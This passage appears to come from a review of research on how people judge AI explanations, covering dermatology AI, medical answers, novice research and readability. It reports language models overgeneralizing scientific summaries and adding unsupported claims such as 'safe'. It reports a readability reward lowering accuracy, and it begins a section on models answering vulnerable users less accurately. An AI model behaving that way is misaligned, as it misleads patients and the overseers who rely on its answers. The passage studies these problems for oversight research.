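When the heat maps were fully correct, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 depending on the statement. In the other three groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. Even in the fully correct group, the link appeared only among people who predicted well. Baer and colleagues had not planned these comparisons as their main test, and some involve fewer than 30 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the pattern holds, a reader's confidence is informative only when the explanation is right and the reader has understood it, and an overseer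 who relies on that confidence doesn't yet know whether either is true.

A heat map on a meaningless curve is very different from a paragraph about a patient's skin. Readers of the paragraph could use their knowledge of skin to catch an error, but that knowledge might also make a false explanation sound right. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to a faithful explanation of bad reasoning.

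### Reading in what was never stated

A fully correct explanation can also leave readers with false beliefs. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a study of 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants read explanations of models that predicted a person's risk of chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful.

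Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. A bar chart showed how much the model relied on each measurement overall. A colored map showed how one person's prediction would change as two measurements varied. A short text gave the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. The fourth was the model itself, printed as an equation or a tree of successive tests.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". Only one of the two could be judged true or false from the explanation. One statement about the bar chart was that increasing BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart shows how much each measurement affects the prediction but not whether it raises or lowers it.

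On the settled statements, people were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the short text and 50% with the printed model. On the open statements, their best score was 39%, with the short text, while random guessing would have scored 33%. People who wrongly answered "true" or "false" to an open statement were more confident than those who recognized that they could not tell, and the difference was significant for the bar chart and the printed model.

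Participants found the map and the bar chart easiest to understand, and Xuan and colleagues conclude that highly comprehensible explanations are more likely to mislead. Their data support this only in part. Participants found the printed model hard to understand, yet they did not do significantly better on its open statement than on those for the map and the chart. Only the results for the short text clearly differed. Each kind of explanation also had its own statements, and some may have been harder than others. The data show more strongly that people did worse on the open statements than on the settled ones for all four kinds. Those who did well on the settled statements were no better at recognising the open ones, so a test that covered only what the explanations said would have missed the problem.

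In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tried to correct such inferences. They first interviewed nine people about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was a set of curves, each showing how an applicant's score would change if one fact about him changed, such as his rate of on-time payments. All nine used the curves to rank how much each fact had affected his current score, often by picking the steepest curve. But how much the score would change if a fact changed can differ from how much the fact's present value contributed to it.

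Giving people more information did not reliably help. When the researchers put three kinds of explanation side by side, some participants used the extra ones to confirm what they already concluded. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable chart didn't correct the error either, because it never told people why the first chart could not answer their question. The researchers then built a chatbot that tells people the explanation on the screen cannot answer their question, gives the reason, and then shows an explanation that can.

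They tested it on 316 people, who saw either the curves or a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the score. Some had no chatbot, some had a version that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and some had the full version. The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked ten questions about new applicants. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer to those six questions.

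| Help before the test | Contribution chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that only pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full chatbot | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot also raised scores on the answerable questions, from 67.6% to 80.4% for the contribution chart, so participants had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. People with the full chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without one, but extra time doesn't explain the gain, because those with the limited version spent nearly as long and did worse. The test came right after the conversation, so the benefit may not last, and people still missed at least a third of the unanswerable questions.

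People's feeling of understanding barely reflected any of this. The full chatbot more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised, but did not significantly change their ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand. With the contribution chart, people whose chatbot only pointed out limits rated the explanation as less detailed than people with no chatbot did. Both groups saw the same kind of chart, but the first had learned what it left out. A developer who relied only on the detail rating would remove a chatbot that had improved people's understanding.

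### What "clear and accurate" is worth

A judge who calls an explanation "clear and accurate" makes two claims. The judge knows best whether the explanation felt clear, but its accuracy depends on the world or on the AI system. A judge who has checked neither may be inferring accuracy from the feeling of clarity.

Baer and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how weak that inference can be. Suppose an overseer has 200 explanations, 100 fully correct and 100 only 55% correct, and one person reads each. If readers say they understand at the rates in the experiment, they will say yes to 59 of the correct explanations and 37 of the poor ones. Of those 96, 61% are fully correct, compared with 50% if the overseer had picked at random. Having many people read each explanation would help, since 59% of readers saying yes is easy to distinguish from 37%. But the participants had also had 20 rounds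 of feedback on their predictions, which someone judging an AI's explanation usually does not get.

A judge's verdict is more reliable when the judge can check the claim. A pharmacist who reads that a pill contains 200 milligrams of ibuprofen can look at the packet. A rating form could include a space for judges to record what they checked and how.

### The cost and the blind spots of tests

Testing readers is affordable for a single experiment. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3.00 for a session that typically took about 12 minutes, or £600 in all. Regulators already require comprehension tests for some medicine labels. But it would be impractical to test readers on each of the thousands of explanations that judges compare during training. Developers could instead test readers on a sample and find out for which kinds of explanation the ratings can be trusted. They could also use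 language models as the predictors, but this would show what a language model can work out from an explanation, and a patient may work out much less.

An easier option, borrowed from Rozenblit and Keil, is to have judges explain the matter in their own words before they rate an explanation of it. This would probably make them less confident, but not necessarily better at telling good explanations from bad. If trying to explain a zipper also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand snow, it may lower a judge's ratings for every explanation by about the same amount. A judge choosing between two explanations would then make the same choice as before. The written answers would be more useful than the lowered ratings, because someone can compare them with the truth. Two researchers in Baer and colleagues' study independently graded what participants had written about the AI's rule and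 agreed on 173 of 200 answers.

The other objection is that a test measures only what the tester thought to ask. For example, in *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues had 69 people predict an AI's moves in an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe, each using one of two sets of explanations. When predictions were marked right or wrong, the two groups' results differed noticeably on only one of 17 moves. The researchers then scored each prediction by how far below its own move the AI rated the predicted one. If the AI gives its own move a score of 60, predicting a move that scores 58 is an error of 2, and predicting one that scores 10 is an error of 50. Measured this way, the groups' results differed noticeably on six moves.

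The cause was a panel in one set that listed the AI's five best options from its previous turn. On three of the six moves, the game had continued much as before, so the list was a good guide. On the other three, the game had changed direction, and people made mistakes by choosing from the outdated list. Marking answers as right or wrong had hidden most of this.

The objection is therefore correct and applies to the other experiments too. The nine people who predicted the AI's classifications well but named the wrong feature would have passed a test of prediction alone. Ratings have the same weakness, because readers can mark an explanation down only for gaps they notice, and the people judging credit card decisions noticed few. But a test at least leaves a list of questions that other people can criticise and extend. Xuan and colleagues recommend adding questions whose right answer is "cannot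 tell from this explanation". To write one, a tester must know the explanation's limits but needn't guess every false belief a reader might form.

Every test also needs an answer key, which is hard to get when an AI has more expertise than anyone who could write one. Prediction tests partly avoid this problem, because the tester can run the system on the changed input and see what it does, but the resulting key covers only the system's behaviour. Suppose a reader correctly predicts that the system will call any mark next to a ruler a melanoma. That reader has understood the system but still doesn't know whether the patient has cancer.

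## How experts and novices judge the same explanation

A dermatologist can check the AI's account of the melanoma by looking for the patch it describes. From thousands of earlier cases, they know what such a patch looks like and how often harmless moles have one. The patient doesn't have this knowledge. If the explanation persuades them that the mark is a melanoma, the explanation itself is their evidence, and they can judge it only by how it sounds and how much they trust its source.

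### Why the same words tell an expert more

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the AI is right about five marks in every six, so that both readers start out 83% sure of its answer. Suppose also that a trained eye can find the patch in 80% of the cases where the AI is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds that the AI is right:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | AI right) / P(observation | AI wrong)

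If an expert looks for the patch and finds it, the odds rise from 5:1 (83%) to 10:1 (91%). If the expert cannot find it, they fall to about 1.7:1 (63%). A novice cannot tell these two cases apart and can observe only that the explanation is fluent and detailed. A language model can write fluent, detailed explanations for wrong answers too. If it does so equally often for right and wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the novice should stay at 83% rather than treat fluency as evidence.

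Some faults take no expertise to find. A patient can notice that an explanation contradicts itself, or that it describes a leg when the photograph shows an arm. But irrelevant detail can make even a simple fault harder to see. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people descriptions of 18 findings in psychology, each with a good or a bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some versions added that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which does not explain why people make the mistake.

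The readers were 81 adults without relevant training, 22 students taking an introductory neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups found the good explanations more satisfying than the bad ones. The untrained adults and the students also preferred explanations that mentioned the brain, and the brain material raised their ratings of the bad explanations most. The students still had this preference after a semester of the course. The brain material did not raise the experts' ratings, and they rated good explanations lower when they contained it.

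The brain material also made the explanations longer, and people may like longer explanations. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*. Readers preferred irrelevant neuroscience to irrelevant material from other sciences, so length cannot be the whole reason the brain material appealed to them.

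Easy reading can have a similar effect. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues had laypeople read real articles about scientific findings, some written for the public and some for specialists. Readers agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgments of them. The popular and specialist articles differed in more than difficulty, but Scharrer and colleagues had found much the same in 2012 with easy and hard texts they wrote themselves.

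Readers who understand more may be right to feel somewhat more confident. But a popular article rarely supplies what a specialist would use to test its claim, such as studies that contradict it. To find out whether explanations lead novices to wrong conclusions, researchers need cases with known answers.

### Skin diagnosis with four kinds of AI help

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used such cases from dermatology to test people with different amounts of training. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on August 4, 2026. The study's 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole, both with and without AI help. The photographs came from a set split equally between melanomas and moles, and between light and dark skin. The researchers chose each person's photographs so that the AI was right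 about exactly ten of the twelve.

Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI, and a third saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth read GPT-4V's explanation of the answer. GPT-4V is a language model that accepts images. On average, laypeople were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with help. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

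| Help | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of help that did the most good when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them notice its mistakes. The overall gains of the four groups did not differ significantly. The evidence is stronger, though not overwhelming, that the language-model explanations did more harm than the bare answer when the AI was wrong (p = 0.035).

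The explanations did better overall only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare answer, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, the explanations would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. The last column matters most for someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and there the explanations were the worst of the four.

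GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it more often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case the AI had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. A layperson could see in the photograph that this was roughly true and feel that they had checked the answer. But they would not know how often harmless moles look like that, which takes training to judge. Xu and colleagues suggest that naming a feature can also change what people see, leading them to interpret an unclear image in the AI's favor.

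Laypeople did not discount poor explanations either. Three dermatologists scored every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, people did better with low-quality language-model explanations than with equally poor heat maps (by 11.7 points) or similar photographs (by 9.2). The poor text still persuaded people, and they benefited because the AI's answer was right.

### Whether the explanations helped physicians

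The study's 153 primary care physicians can't be compared directly with the laypeople because their task was much harder. They typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph, with a list of 445 skin diseases to help them complete the names. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time.

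Language-model explanations clearly helped compared with no AI, raising that figure by 17.7 points. The AI's answer alone raised it by 25.8 points. The explanations may have reduced the benefit, but the 8.1-point difference was not significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4 relative to the answer alone.

Reports on the published version differ in how much they emphasize this result. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writes that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures as the preprint and adds that the difference is not statistically significant. It is therefore unclear whether the explanations hindered physicians. The explanations did improve how well physicians'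 confidence matched their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

Wrong answers from the AI barely changed the physicians' accuracy. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author interprets this to mean that an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced user, the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

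That interpretation is plausible, but the accuracy figures support it only weakly. Physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so they could lose at most 11.5 points on average, less than laypeople lost with any kind of help. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway loses no accuracy by adopting the AI's wrong one. Counting how often physicians switched to the AI's mistake would be a better test.

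To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants deferential if all their correct answers came on photographs where the AI was also correct. A significantly higher share of students than physicians were deferential, and the share was also higher among people with less knowledge of skin disease. But the measure partly reflects skill. Someone who ignored the AI's wrong answers and gave different wrong answers would still count as deferential, and students are more likely than physicians to do that. The result fits the idea that expertise protects people from the AI's mistakes, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from resisting the AI.

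The researchers also varied whether people gave their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes for both laypeople and physicians when the AI was wrong. The detailed results are less clear. After both rounds of answers, the order made no significant difference to overall accuracy for either group. The share of deferential laypeople was about 8 points higher when the AI went first, which could be chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with language-model explanations. Asking physicians to commit to a diagnosis first is an easy precaution, but this study is weak evidence for it.

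Medical training also offers less protection where it supplies no relevant knowledge. In two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 223 physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI sorted fictional patients into those likely to respond well to the drug and those likely to respond less well. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered. They had no prior experience of the disease, so they could check the AI only against these recoveries. According to a Russian news report, *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (Хусаинов, 2026), they often followed the AI's classification even when the recoveries showed that it was wrong. In one experiment, they failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

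Even specialists do not all benefit from AI explanations in their own field. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 34 of the 76 dermatologists did better with explanations than with the AI's answer alone, 20 did worse and 22 did the same, though some of this variation is probably due to chance.

### Rating answers without making a diagnosis

Judges who train AI systems usually rate text without making their own diagnosis. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied how laypeople do this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), a version of which appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The researchers took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, already an old model when the study appeared, answer them too. Four physicians marked each AI answer as accurate, "maybe" or inaccurate. The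 researchers used these marks to select 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy answers, and added 30 answers by doctors.

Three groups of 100 people each read ten questions and answers. The first group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. The second group rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer | Judged valid | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) |
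|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.58 | 4.26 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.48 | 4.06 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.97 | 3.85 |

Laypeople accepted the less accurate AI answers about as readily as the doctors' answers (the difference between 87% and 81% was not significant). They also felt they understood the AI's answers better, whether or not physicians had found them accurate. One patient on the website asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that a collapsed lung usually causes the problem, and described how a tube drains the air. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A layperson could not tell from GPT-3's answer that it had missed the usual cause.

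The figures may make laypeople look somewhat worse than they are. An answer could count as low accuracy because three of the four physicians had marked it "maybe", and calling such an answer valid is not a serious error. The participants were also imagining someone else's problem, and might have read more carefully if it had been their own.

The third group read the same kinds of answers with randomly assigned labels naming the source as a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference, but people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them.

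Physicians' ratings also depended on whether they knew who had written each answer. The six who did not know rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally, while the three who did rated the AI's significantly lower for accuracy and completeness. Experts evidently rely on their beliefs about AI as well as their medical knowledge, though nine physicians are too few to show how much these beliefs matter.

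Experts also gave lower ratings in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen people with varying expertise rated an AI's answers about the inner parts of two small neural networks, such as which part responds to dogs. One network generates faces and the other sorts pictures into ten classes. The table shows average ratings out of five.

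| Rating | Beginners | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, face generator | 4.29 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Correctness, picture sorter | 4.45 | 3.99 | 3.72 |
| Ease of understanding, face generator | 4.08 | 4.19 | 3.75 |
| Ease of understanding, picture sorter | 4.48 | 4.05 | 3.69 |

The experts' lower ratings may reflect "appropriate skepticism", as Chouman and colleagues describe them, but the ratings can't confirm this. An automatic check found that more than 94% of the answers quoted the networks' statistics correctly, so the experts were not marking down many wrong figures. They may have noticed poor reasoning around the figures, or they may just be harsher. A researcher could find out by planting known errors and counting how many each group caught.

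Two raters gave the same answer an identical correctness score only about a third of the time. Chouman and colleagues attribute this low agreement to experts' stricter standards, but the gap between groups, roughly two-thirds of a point, seems too small to explain all of it. Some of the disagreement was probably between people with the same level of expertise.

### When novices look things up

A novice who lacks the knowledge to check an explanation can try to acquire it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each of two possible answers was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. Finally,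 they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and revised their estimates again.

The research made them more confident in GPT-4's right answers and, to a lesser extent, in its wrong ones. After hours of work, they chose the right answer about 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so they would have done about as well by accepting all its answers.

Their own accounts suggest this happened because many took a failure to find anything against GPT-4's answer as support for it. "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer," one wrote after siding with GPT-4 on a question it had got wrong.

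Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but people may have given it too much weight. Suppose a novice starts out 75% sure of the AI, and 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, through misunderstanding, for 5% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the novice's confidence should drop to 33% after finding a contradiction and rise to 80% after finding none. Out of 100 wrong answers, confidence should therefore fall for 30 and rise for 70, but the average should still drop from 75% to about 66%.

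The same holds for other numbers, as long as the novice judges correctly how often research exposes a mistake. But the participants' average confidence in wrong answers went up, so they must have overestimated how likely they were to find a mistake if there was one, or favored whatever agreed with GPT-4 (confirmation bias).

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but these did not improve their accuracy. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. The novices had no way to pick out the useful questions, as a specialist could have done.

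Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a language model did better on hard questions than people or the model did alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

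Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, they score about 55. If the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, the person can score 82 by answering the 40 questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the other 60, of which 42 are right. This beats what either would score alone, but the person accepts all 18 of the model's mistakes on those 60 questions. A high team score therefore does not show that the person can oversee the model on subjects they do not know. The strategy also helps less as models learn to answer the questions that people can answer themselves.

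Recchia and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to expert judges, or to stronger oversight schemes such as a full debate. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. A newer model would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but a novice might find those that remain even harder to detect.

### What experts overlook

Experts are better placed to judge whether an explanation is true, but they can be bad at judging whether anyone else will understand it. People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, a problem economists named the curse of knowledge in 1989. One form of it is overestimating how many people know a fact, the finding Weisberg and colleagues used as an example.

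Elizabeth Newton demonstrated the curse of knowledge in her 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed half the time, but listeners named only 3 of 120 songs. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads and did not allow for listeners hearing only the taps.

More expertise can make people worse at predicting how beginners will perform. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would need for tasks such as using a cell phone. The experts underestimated the time more than people with intermediate experience did, and prompts designed to correct the error did not help them.

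An expert reading an explanation may fill in missing steps without noticing. For example, the sentence "The mark has an off-center patch with no visible pattern, so it is probably a melanoma" leaves out that harmless moles tend to have an even pattern. A dermatologist supplies that fact automatically and finds the sentence complete, while a patient sees no connection between the patch and melanoma.

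The same habit can hide an error. It could lead a mathematician to accept Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, while a beginner who substituted zeros would find the mistake.

Experts may also be worse off with the explanations that beginners need. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1998), in *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design*, taught apprentice electricians to read circuit diagrams. Inexperienced apprentices learned more from diagrams with built-in explanatory text than from diagrams alone, while the reverse was true for more experienced apprentices. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that people can hold only a little new information in mind at once. The text spares beginners from working out what each part does, but more experienced readers still have to read it and match it to what they already know.

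The effect extends beyond electricians. *A Cornerstone of Adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 60 experiments. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more guidance, by about half a standard deviation, while those with more prior knowledge did better with less guidance, by a slightly smaller margin.

These experiments measured learning, and judges may not prefer the explanation they learn most from. But suppose a dermatologist has to choose between two explanations of the melanoma, one that only names the patch and one that also describes an ordinary mole and says why the difference matters. The dermatologist would find the shorter one complete and quicker to read, and would learn nothing new from the longer one. They could reasonably choose the shorter one, although the patient could follow only the longer one.

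## Reading level and simplification

A patient who needs the longer explanation of the melanoma must also be able to read it. In 2022 and 2023 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, tested the reading of people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The table gives the averages from its report, *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

| Literacy level | Share of adults | What readers at this level can do |
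|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | 9% | Understand single sentences and very short, simple paragraphs |
| Level 1 | 17% | Find clearly signposted information on a single page |
| Level 2 | 31% | Find information in longer texts and make simple inferences |
| Level 3 | 31% | Combine and evaluate information from long or dense texts |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 12% | Follow long, abstract texts and weigh subtle claims against evidence |

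The share of adults at or below Level 1 ranges from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. Explanations that contain numbers exclude more people, since 31% of adults are at or below Level 1 in either literacy or numeracy, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports that over about a decade, literacy rose significantly in only two of 27 countries and economies and fell in 11.

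On the survey's 500-point scale, where most levels span 50 points, adults with a college education scored 33 points higher than those who had only finished secondary school, who scored 43 points higher than those who had not finished it. A developer who hires only college graduates as judges will therefore learn little about whether weaker readers can follow an explanation. But schooling does not reliably predict how well any one person reads. About 1.7% of the people surveyed could not complete even the background questionnaire, mostly because they did not speak the language well enough, yet 31% of this group had a qualification beyond secondary school.

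### What a readability formula measures

Testing readers takes time, so writers often use a formula instead. One of the best known, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs to understand a text. J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues developed it for the US Navy in 1975, after testing sailors on passages from training manuals.

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

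A passage of 100 words, 5 sentences and 150 syllables has 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 9.9, so a tenth-grader should be able to read it.

Long words and long sentences tend to go with difficult texts, so a hospital could reasonably use the formula to decide which of its leaflets to rewrite first. The formula is much less useful for judging a single explanation. "A field is a ring" has five one-syllable words and a grade of −1.8, which is below kindergarten. The sentence is true in algebra, where a ring is a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply, and a field is a kind of ring in which one can also divide. A child knows all five words, but most adults wouldn't understand the sentence. The much easier sentence "Elephants are enormous animals" has a grade of 15.5, which is college level.

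The formula also ignores meaning. "This mark is harmless" and "This mark is cancer" have the same grade, and shuffling the words in either sentence doesn't change it.

Even instructions made of easy words can confuse people. The National Academies' *Health Literacy* (2015) describes a study that found 53 different phrases for "take one tablet a day" in the prescriptions one health system issued in eight hours. One of the researchers said that drug labels look simple but are not clear, and that someone who can read a label may still be unable to take the drug safely.

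A good readability score is even weaker evidence of comprehension when someone has written the text to achieve it. The system in *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) answers questions about diabetes and repeatedly revises each answer to lower it to a sixth-grade reading level. It reached that level in 96.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the test. The researchers report that people also perceived the answers as more accessible, but patients might feel they understand the advice and still misread it.

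Developers also cannot rely on judges to spot unclear text by reading it. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate how well 240 AI outputs, mostly advice about imagined encounters at sea, would support a decision-maker's comprehension. The raters were guessing what someone else would understand, and they agreed little, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The figure is rough because few pairs of raters had scored many of the same outputs.

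### When shorter sentences are harder to follow

Cutting long sentences in two is an easy way to lower a text's reading grade level, but it often removes a word such as "because" or "so" that showed how the two halves were related.

Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch and colleagues studied connections between the parts of a text in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996). In one experiment, junior high school students read one of four versions of a text about heart disease. The fullest version spelled out how each sentence related to the one before it and how each paragraph related to the topic. The sparsest version left readers to work out these relationships themselves.

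Students who knew little about the subject, and so lacked the knowledge to fill gaps in the sparse text, understood more from the fuller one. Students who knew more did better with the sparse text, but only on tasks that required inference or problem solving. The gaps did not help them answer questions about what the text had said. McNamara and colleagues think the gaps made these students use their own knowledge to connect the ideas and so understand them more deeply.

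Tenaha O'Reilly and McNamara narrowed this finding in *Reversing the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (2007). Gaps helped knowledgeable readers only if they were less skilled at reading. Skilled readers who knew the subject did better with the fuller text. Spelling out the connections therefore seems the safer choice when an explanation has to serve a mixed audience, although some experts will find it tedious.

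A readability formula can favor the wrong text here. Suppose an AI system could explain the melanoma in any of these ways:

| Explanation | Grade |
|---|---|
| The mark has a patch with no pattern. It may be cancer. | 0.5 |
| Harmless moles tend to have an even pattern, so a patch with no pattern is a sign that the mark may be cancer. | 7.7 |
| Harmless moles tend to have an even pattern. This mark has a patch with no pattern, so it may be cancer. | 3.1 |

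Only the version with the lowest grade level leaves out why the patch matters. The last version shows that a writer can shorten sentences and keep the reasoning, but the formula doesn't measure whether the reasoning is kept.

### What simplification leaves out

Replacing a technical phrase can change what a text claims. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) includes one simplified passage that keeps the phrase "arbitrary threshold" and another that has "chosen limit". A reader who sees "chosen" instead of "arbitrary" could think somebody had a good reason for picking this limit, and miss that a different one might have served just as well. Experts edited the AI's versions to preserve the scientific meaning, which a reader who needs the simple version could not have done.

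Medical texts have the same problem. According to *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025), earlier studies found that simplification often made text more readable but introduced factual errors, shifts in meaning and omissions. *RephQA* (2025) used 533 questions and answers from patient education websites to compare ways of making AI answers more readable. Training models with a reward for readability made their answers much easier to read but often less accurate. In two examples, the simpler answer lacked key facts that the original model had included. The paper measured accuracy indirectly, through multiple-choice questions, so some of the loss may come from missing information rather than false statements.

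Leaving out information that limits a claim can be just as harmful. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They classed a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category of people or things, stated a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

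One of the original texts concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. A summary by Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the word "safe".

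The table shows how often conclusions were broad in 100 medical abstracts and in summaries of them. Each model summarized the abstracts once after a plain request and once after being told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
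| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy backfired with every model here except Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in any version that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. Human experts who summarized medical articles for physicians also did not significantly broaden the conclusions, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of the same articles.

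A broader conclusion can still be true. One summary changed "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" when describing coffee's effect on irregular heartbeats, and the new claim may well be true. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence supported the broader claims. They also asked for summaries rather than simpler language, and they tested no model newer than March 2025. Their results still show that a summary can claim more than its source does even when it reads smoothly and contains no invented facts.

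The same sentence can mislead one reader and not another. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2025) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and reports that their interpretations differ. A scientist who reads this statement as "on average, in the patients studied" could approve it for a patient who reads it as "in me".

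### Less accurate answers for some users

A weaker reader may also get a less accurate explanation. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three language models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 school science questions that each model answered correctly in one of their comparisons.

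| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
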